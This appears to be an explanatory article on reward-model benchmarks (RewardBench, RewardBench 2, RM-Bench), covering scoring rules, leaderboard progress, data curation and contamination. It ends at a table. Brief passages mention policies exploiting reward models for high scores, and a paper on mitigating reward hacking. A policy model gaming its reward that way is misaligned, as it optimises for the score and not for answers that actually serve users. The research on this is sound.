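# Reward model accuracy on RewardBench and RewardBench 2: rising scores, saturation and what the scores predict

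## What the two benchmarks measure and how they score a reward model

A reward model, usually a modified language model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of chatbots train reward models on people's judgements of answers, then use the scores to train other language models or to choose among their outputs. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are public tests of reward models. Each consists of prompts with answers of known quality and mainly measures accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest score. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released *RewardBench*, the first test of its kind, on 20 March 2024. A harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), followed a year later.

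### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. That model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, human labellers mark the one they prefer, and the developers train the reward model on these pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers. In the last phase, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

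The policy does not simply chase the score. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood before this phase. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text in its training data. A policy that drifts a long way from its starting point can end up with high scores for bad answers.

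Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without training the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the best of several sampled answers for a later round of fine-tuning.

### How each kind of reward model reaches a verdict

To build a classifier reward model, developers take a language model and put a new output layer on it that returns a single number. They usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

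$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The training loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$. It is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The benchmarks therefore compare answers to the same prompt and ignore the absolute scores.

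Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the resulting chat model still contains a reward model, which one can read off from its probabilities. The RLHF objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

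$Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and it is there to make the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is therefore the same for two answers to one prompt, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The answer with the higher reward is the one with the larger log-ratio, meaning that it gained more probability during training relative to the reference model.

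Suppose training raised the log-probability of one answer from −50 to −46 and lowered that of another from −40 to −41. The first answer scores higher, at +4 against −1, even though the trained model is still far more likely to write the second. Without the reference model, the second would score higher. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper behind RewardBench, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested fourteen DPO models without their reference models, and all of them lost between 4.5 and 18 points of accuracy. Using a similar but wrong reference model lowered scores to about the level of guessing. This causes problems in practice because some developers release DPO models without stating clearly which reference model they used.

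A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and its answers and writes a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. On RewardBench it picks the better of two answers. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each generative model in two ways. In the ranking set-up, the model gets all four answers to a prompt and picks the best. In the rating set-up, it gets one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated answer wins. Models often give several answers the same rating, so a right answer that ties for first place earns partial credit: 0.5 in a two-way tie, 0.33 in a three-way tie and 0.25 in a four-way tie. These fractional scores appear in about 2% of the rows in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a record of item-by-item results. The published score for each generative model is the better of its two set-ups, which gives it a small advantage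 over classifiers.

### RewardBench: pairs of answers

RewardBench contains 2,985 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason to prefer the chosen answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Ordinary preference data is noisier, and on some older test sets people disagree so often about which answer is better that accuracy levels off between 60% and 70%.

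The trios fall into four sections. Chat has 358, drawn from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, which test open-ended conversation. Many of these pair answers that differ widely in quality, such as a strong model's answer and a weak one's, or an answer rated 10 and one rated 1. Chat Hard has 456. Of these, 37 pair MT Bench answers that have similar ratings, and the other 419 come from LLMBar, where many of the wrong answers read well but respond to a slightly different request.

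Safety has 740 trios, drawn from the XSTest and Do-Not-Answer datasets and Ai2's own collection of refusals. The right answer is to refuse in 490 of them and to help in the other 250, where the prompt merely contains alarming words. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would therefore get 66% on this section. Reasoning is the largest section, with 1,431 trios. It has 447 mathematics problems, each with a reference solution and a model's incorrect one, and 984 programming tasks in six languages, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The two programs often differ by only a token or two (a token is a word or piece of a word).

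Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every trio counts equally because, according to the *RewardBench* software's documentation, averaging by subset would give too much weight to small subsets such as those from MT Bench. In Reasoning, mathematics and code count for half each, although there are more code trios. The four section scores then count equally, so the weight of a single trio varies: one Chat trio contributes 0.07 points to the four-section average, and one code trio about 0.013. Two verdicts in Chat can therefore decide a lead of a tenth of a point. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes small numerical discrepancies, linked to how modern models encode word positions, that higher-precision arithmetic reduces but does not remove.

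The 2024 paper has a fifth section, Prior Sets, and quoted scores differ noticeably depending on whether they include it. It holds about 17,200 comparisons from four older test sets: two from the AI company Anthropic on helpful and harmless answers, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The section's score is the unweighted average of the four sets' scores. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each other section because the data is noisy and the tasks aren't clearly defined. Some reward models had also been trained on the training portions of these datasets.

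ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that led the paper's table, shows the effect. It scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets:

$$\frac{96.9+76.8+92.2+97.3+0.5\times74.3}{4.5}=89.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{96.9+76.8+92.2+97.3}{4}=90.8$$

Including Prior Sets in the average can change how models rank, because DPO models tend to do badly on that section. The classifier RM-Mistral-7B beats the DPO model StableLM 2 12B Chat by 79.3 to 77.4 with Prior Sets included, but loses by 79.8 to 81.0 on the four main sections alone. The paper's full table mixes the two averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Prior Sets result there, so its 88.1 is a four-section average and should be compared with ArmoRM's four-section average of 90.8, not the 89.0 that includes Prior Sets.

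### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

RewardBench took most of its prompts from existing tests, some of which developers also use to measure finished language models. A reward model could do well on these prompts partly because its training data contained them. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues started from about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. Roughly 70% are unseen human prompts, mostly unreleased questions from WildChat, which collects real chatbot conversations with the users' consent. The team also checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations and found none. They took most of the answers from twenty language models, because they found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

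| Domain | Prompts | The right answer | The wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, according to two language model judges | Contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach incorrect results |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request as a written rubric requires | Comply with it |
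| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt | Respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | Plainly wrong answers |

The labels vary in reliability. Small programs check the constraints in Precise Instruction Following, and team members reviewed every Math item by hand. For Factuality, the team relied on agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with spot checks, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Judges from either model family are therefore scored against labels that a model from the same family helped produce.

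In every RewardBench 2 domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy in these domains. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count for as much as the 495 in Focus.

Ties needs a different scoring rule because its questions have many right answers, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow". The score is a weighted mix of two checks. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong answer. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "indigo" 2.0, the other five colors something in between, and "brown" 1.5. It passes the first check because all seven colors score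 above "brown". It fails the second because "indigo" scores 0.5 above "brown", while "red" scores 3.0 above "indigo". During RLHF, this reward model would push the policy harder towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly.

The four-answer format is harder than the pair format even when the prompts and the reward model stay the same. One Math prompt is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle, and the three wrong answers call it obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives the right answer a score of 2.1 and the wrong ones 0.4, 1.6 and 2.3. In a RewardBench-style test, with one wrong answer drawn at random, it would score the right answer higher two times out of three. On RewardBench 2 it gets no credit for this prompt, because one wrong answer scored higher than the right one.

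A reward model that wins 90% of pairs would beat all three wrong answers to a prompt only 73% of the time (0.9³) if the three comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because all three involve the same right answer, and a right answer with a high score tends to beat every wrong one. This is also why guessing yields 25% rather than 12.5%. If the wrong answers are similarly difficult, the true figure lies between 73% and 90%. Part of the roughly 20-point average drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 that Malik and colleagues report could therefore come from the format rather than from harder prompts.

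## The published scores from 2024 to 2026, by kind and size of model

The best published score on RewardBench rose from 84.0 at its launch in March 2024 to 97.8 in July 2025. On RewardBench 2, the best score rose from 77.2 at its launch in June 2025 to 86.5 that July. One 8-billion-parameter classifier achieved both July scores, outscoring models almost nine times its size, mostly because of its training data.

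### The leaders on RewardBench

The overall scores below are four-section averages, without Prior Sets.

| Date | Reward model | Overall | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 96.9 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 59.0 |
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 76.8 |
| Autumn 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
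| Autumn 2024 | The same, retrained on cleaned data | 94.3 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Late 2024 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | The same, 40M-pair version | 97.8 | – | – | – | – |

The first two rows come from Lambert and colleagues, and the two for autumn 2024 come from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives only overall scores for the last three. Both Skywork papers are by Skywork AI, which developed the models. Starling's headline score at launch was 81.5, which counted Prior Sets as a full fifth section. Its row is only roughly comparable with the others, since Reasoning scores changed after the launch. Between two versions of the RewardBench paper, the Reasoning score of Ai2's chat model Tulu 2 DPO 70B fell from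 88.9 to 74.1, while that of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat rose from 85.9 to 89.6.

Chat scores were close to the maximum from the start, and most of the later progress came from Chat Hard. That section accounted for about 4.5 points of ArmoRM's 6.8-point lead over Starling. Between ArmoRM and the first Skywork model, the Chat Hard score rose by 14.6 points, while the other three sections fell by 0.2 to 1.2 points each. Starling struggled with particular kinds of Chat Hard pairs. It scored 91.9 on the MT Bench pairs but only 31.3, below the 50 expected by chance, on a set of LLMBar pairs in which the wrong answer responds to a similar but different prompt. ArmoRM scored 67.9 on the same LLMBar pairs.

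An experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024) links the jump in Chat Hard scores to training data. They trained the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on three datasets. The model scored 71.7 on Chat Hard when trained on Preference 700K, a widely used mixture of eight public datasets. It scored 87.5 with 378,000 pairs from public sources the team chose, and 91.4 with about 80,000 pairs selected from those. The team's sources included OffsetBias, a set of pairs similar to much of Chat Hard, in which the wrong answer reads well but contains specific errors.

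With an average of 97.8 across the four sections, no section can score below 91.2. The section scores add up to 14 points more than those of the 94.3 model. That model was 5.8 points short of perfect on Chat and Reasoning combined, so at least 8.2 points of the gain must have come from Chat Hard and Safety.

The table also makes progress after 2024 look faster than it was. In October 2024 Liu and colleagues (2024) already had a 27B model that scored 96.8, above the 96.4 of July 2025. They had trained it on a further refined selection of pairs, and did not release it because they could not tell whether the gain was real or a sign of overfitting. The leading models were also closely related by then. According to Liu and colleagues (2025), 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. ArmoRM's scores determined which answer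 counted as better in about 73% of the 80,000 Skywork pairs used to train its successor.

### The leaders on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 reopened a gap between good models. Every overall score in this table uses the official format and all six domains.

| Date | Reward model | Overall | Factuality | Math | Ties | Precise Instruction Following | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
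| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 77.2 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 55.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| June 2025 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 83.2 | 37.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| June 2025 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| By July 2025 | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 54.4 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
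| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 66.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| July 2025 | The same, 40M-pair version | 86.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 97.3 | 99.2 |

Most of the gain again came from one domain, Precise Instruction Following. The Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs beat QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the best classifier at launch, by 7.4 points overall. About 4.8 of those points came from this domain, where the Skywork model scored 66.2 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2. Classifiers had been weak at checking added constraints, and several scored below 40, where guessing yields 25. The domain has only 160 prompts, but a 29-point gap is far too large to be noise.

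On Ties, by contrast, the Skywork model scored 81.2, below QRM and INF-ORM and well below LMUnit, a generative reward model that checks an answer against a rubric of separate requirements. Leaving out Ties would make the Skywork model look better relative to all three.

### Classifiers, DPO models and judges

In mid-2024, classifiers scored far higher than other openly available models. In the RewardBench paper, the best classifier (ArmoRM) scored 89.0 overall, compared with 77.4 for the best DPO model (StableLM 2 12B Chat) and 75.4 for the best open generative judge (Llama 3 70B Instruct). Excluding the Prior Sets section reduces ArmoRM's lead over StableLM from 11.6 points to 9.8.

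Lambert and colleagues noticed that several DPO models excelled on Chat Hard without doing well overall. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored below 70 overall but got 83.6 on the neighbouring-prompt pairs on which Starling did badly, almost 16 points more than ArmoRM. This strength never produced a high overall score, and by June 2025 the 25 leading entries in the RewardBench 2 launch table included no DPO-implicit reward models.

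Generative judges caught up once developers began to train them for judging. In October 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general chat model, had a RewardBench score of 86.7, while SFR-LLaMA-3.1-70B-Judge, trained as a judge, had a self-reported 92.7. Developers then trained judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues (2025) list developer-reported scores for three such judges: 92.9 for RM-R1 at 32 billion parameters, 93.3 for J1 at 70 billion, and 93.9 for EvalPlanner at 70 billion. These scores match but don't exceed those of the Skywork classifiers from autumn 2024, which are smaller and produce no text. J1's score also depended heavily on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7, lower than GPT-4o.

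On RewardBench 2, general-purpose chat models competed well without any training as judges. In the revised results of Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5, above every classifier in the launch table, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, level with INF-ORM. Both are below the 8B Skywork classifier, which scored 84.1. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 67.7 in the launch table, so scores under the same model name can differ widely.

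Judges and classifiers have different weaknesses. When RewardBench 2 launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash led the best classifier by 18 points on Precise Instruction Following and by 11 on Math, where working through the problem helps. The classifier led by 9 on Focus and 5 on Safety. Malik and colleagues note that AI companies' content filters may have blocked some of the Safety requests, so part of that gap may not reflect judgement.

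Combining many judges' votes closes most of the gap. Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with all the language models that had helped label their training data, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. The ensemble scored 83.2 on RewardBench 2, about one point below the 26-million-pair classifier and three below the 40-million-pair version. A single 8B model had therefore learned to judge about as well as the whole panel, at a tiny fraction of the cost per answer. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current frontier models would do.

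### What size adds

Larger reward models usually score higher, though not by much and not in every family. In the 2024 tests of DPO models, Tulu 2 DPO rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion, with its largest gain on Safety (73.3 to 83.9). Qwen1.5-Chat stayed flat, with 68.7 at 7 billion, 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion. Its Chat score rose from 53.6 to 62.3, but its Reasoning score fell from 90.4 to 85.5. Lambert and colleagues suspected that the test answers were too unlike the text these models had learned from.

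The Skywork-Reward-V2 series is a cleaner test, because all of its models learned from the same 26 million pairs.

| Base model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 |

The smallest of these, at 0.6 billion parameters, scores about as high on RewardBench as the 34-billion-parameter model that led in March 2024. Larger models gain less on RewardBench, where scores are saturating, than on RewardBench 2. Doubling the Qwen3 model from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds 0.3 points on RewardBench and 2.7 on RewardBench 2. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the gain is 8.5 points on RewardBench and 16.9 on RewardBench 2.

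Ai2 ran a similar comparison at larger sizes. Malik and colleagues trained 120 classifiers, varying the base model, data and training settings. Two of the base models came in both 8B and 70B versions. The table shows the best run for each version, all trained on the same combined data.

| Base model | Average | Factuality | Math | Ties | Precise Instruction Following | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
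| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 38.8 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 72.2 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 36.9 | 86.9 | 77.8 |

The 70B models have nearly nine times the parameters of the 8B models and score 3.3 points higher in one family and 4.0 in the other. In both families, the larger model does better on factual questions and mathematics and scores equally good answers far more evenly (the Ties domain), but it does slightly worse on everything else and clearly worse on Focus. Without Ties, the 70B Tulu model's lead over the 8B one would shrink to 0.3 points, and the Llama lead to 1.5. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the larger models, because Ai2 tuned its settings mainly on the 8B models and ran only selected combinations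 at 70B.

### How an 8B model overtook 70B models

Better data can easily raise scores by more than the three or four points that size may add. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on SynPref-40M, a pool of 40 million preference pairs they gathered from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. Many of the labels are unreliable, so the team developed a way to extend a limited amount of careful human judgement to the whole pool.

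The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before calling it correct. The team then trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and searched the pool for more pairs like the ones it found hard. The number to fetch depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label:

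$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The method added eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, four for each pair it got right with a confidence of $p=0.55$, and one for each it got right at $p=0.9$. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The next round's reward model was trained on these labelled pairs.

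The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labour. The team trained a second reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language model judges or the best reward model from the first stage, which left about 26 million pairs. For the 40M version, the team also added back pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. This raised the RewardBench score from 96.4 to 97.8 and the RewardBench 2 score from 84.1 to 86.5, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

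Human labelling was a small but essential part of the work. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. After eight rounds, a model trained on the uncurated pairs averaged 72.2 over six benchmarks, including RewardBench. Filtering the pairs with language models and a reward model, without human guidance, raised the average to 74.2. Human guidance raised it to 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. More data did little on its own. A model trained on all the popular public datasets scored 79.5 on RewardBench, while one trained only on Infinity-Preference, one of those datasets, scored 88.1.

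New training objectives contributed little to these scores. The V2 models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues (2024) had already tried seven alternatives on the 27B Gemma model, and the best scored 93.7, against 93.8 for Bradley-Terry. Researchers still experiment with the model's structure for other reasons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual output layer with a set of non-negative factors, only a few of which are active for any one answer, to make it harder for a policy to exploit superficial cues such as length.

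The comparison is between a small model trained on new data and large models trained on old data, so it doesn't show that 8B models are now as good as 70B ones. Liu and colleagues (2025) capped the released V2 series at 8 billion parameters to keep training affordable and the models practical to use. They acknowledge that larger base models do better, which Ai2's paired runs also show.

### What the base model and training settings add

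Whether an 8B model beat the 70B models also depended on its base model. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 on RewardBench, short of INF-ORM's 95.1, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.4. Both 8B models beat INF-ORM on RewardBench 2, but the Llama model scored 5.9 points higher than the Qwen model. The base models' age and size don't predict the order well. In further runs on the curated data, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 69.8 on RewardBench 2, while the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.2.

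Ai2's runs show that much of the difference in scores comes from how developers trained the base model after pretraining. Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on five versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The one built on the raw pretrained version averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, those built on Ai2's three Tulu versions scored between 68.2 and 68.7, and the one built on Meta's Instruct version scored 72.8. The 7.9-point spread is about twice the gain from moving to 70B. Particular skills also carry over from the base model to the reward model. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is strong at mathematics, and the reward model built on it scored 71.6 on Math, higher than either of the 70B models.

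Ai2 also varied the training data in these runs, using the 80,000 Skywork pairs, its own Tulu mixture of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, or both. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the Skywork pairs gave 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the Tulu pairs gave 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. Using both datasets raised the average for every base model tested, most of all for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which went from 64.5 with the better single dataset to 73.3.

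Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. Ai2 found that a second pass often helps. With the Tulu data and a moderate learning rate, the average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 60.0 after one pass to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. At a learning rate about seven times higher, each extra pass lowered the average, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8.

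## What harder tests of the same models show

By 2025 the gaps between the best models on RewardBench were about the size of the test's sampling error. On harder tests, two models with the same RewardBench score could differ by ten points or more. One leading classifier scored 94.3 on RewardBench but did worse than chance on a harder test when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the right one. Part of the rise in RewardBench scores was therefore specific to that benchmark, though the newest models on record improved on the harder tests too.

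### How small a gap RewardBench can resolve

A RewardBench score is an estimate, because a different sample of similar prompts would have given a slightly different figure. Suppose a reward model has the same probability $p$ of being right on every trio. Given how RewardBench weights its sections, the standard error of the overall score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{16}\left(\frac{1}{358}+\frac{1}{456}+\frac{1}{740}+\frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{1}{447}+\frac{1}{984}\right]\right)}$$

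At $p=0.95$, the standard error is 0.46 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Chat has 12% of the trios but contributes 39% of the variance, because each of its trios carries the most weight.

Comparing two models is a little easier because they are tested on the same trios, so any mistakes they share cancel out. For two models near 95%, a gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about 1.3 points when their mistakes are unrelated, or 0.9 points when they share half their mistakes.

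Nine of the older open models that Liu and colleagues (2025) list score between 93.1 and 95.1 on RewardBench, with adjacent scores at most 0.7 points apart. These differences are large enough to separate the top of the group from the bottom but too small to rank neighbouring models. The gap between 95.1 and 96.4 is borderline, and the gap between 96.4 and 97.8 is large enough to be real. A model better than the one at 97.8 could gain at most 2.2 points, and less if some of the labels are wrong.

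### Models with the same score

A high RewardBench score does not reliably mean a good reward model. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Compared with models that scored about 80 on RewardBench, those that scored above 90 sometimes did better on the newer benchmarks, sometimes worse, and sometimes about the same. The table shows some of the models.

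| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 84.7 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
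| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 57.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 83.4 |

PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with checkable answers, and RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday request. ArmoRM and the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model are level on RewardBench, but the Skywork model leads by about ten points or more on RM-Bench, PPE Correctness, RMB and JudgeBench. QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats FsfairX by almost ten points on RewardBench and by a wider margin on RewardBench 2, but scores lower than FsfairX on the other four tests.

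The model in the last row, however, has the highest score on RewardBench and on every other test, so the latest gains were broad. The stagnation was among the closely related models of autumn 2024 to early 2025.

### Overlap with the test, and tuning to it

High scores might partly reflect training on the test's prompts. In autumn 2024 the RewardBench team told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in its training data might overlap with the benchmark. Those 5,000 prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the users' requests and the answers. The team suspected that Llama had seen the RewardBench prompts, some of which come from widely used public datasets such as Alpaca, in its own training.

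A script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found 5,402 overlapping prompts in Skywork's data, matching 673 RewardBench prompts. Skywork deleted the affected Magpie Ultra pairs and released the remaining data as version 0.2, which still had 445 overlapping prompts, matching 460 RewardBench prompts. The script also found overlap in other datasets, including 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K.

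Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained both of their models on the cleaned data, and scores rose from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model. Gains of this size could be noise, but if the overlap had helped much, the scores would have dropped. Deleting every remaining match made almost no difference. These results are plausible because seeing a prompt in training doesn't reveal which of the test's two answers is correct. For the V2 models, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed prompt overlaps with all their benchmarks, then searched the answers and found no further contamination.

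Choosing training data that suits the benchmark seems to have mattered more than overlap. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork pairs were selected to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. They trained the same 8B Tulu model with the same settings, once on the general Tulu pairs and once on the Skywork pairs. The Skywork pairs raised the RewardBench score from 78.8 to 87.1 and the RewardBench 2 score from 60.0 to 65.8, but the RM-Bench score fell slightly, from 66.9 to 66.1, and the PPE Correctness score fell from 60.8 to 59.5.

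Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for Ai2's own. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had optimised for the first version until it became a poorer measure of general quality.

### RM-Bench: correctness against style

Liu, Yao and colleagues argued in *RM-Bench* (October 2024) that existing tests often pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, except for harmful requests, where an uncensored model wrote the unsafe answers.

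The test has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each correct answer starts as a detailed text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o then removes the formatting to make a plain version, and summarises that to make a concise one. The incorrect answer goes through the same steps. Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons for each prompt:

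| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

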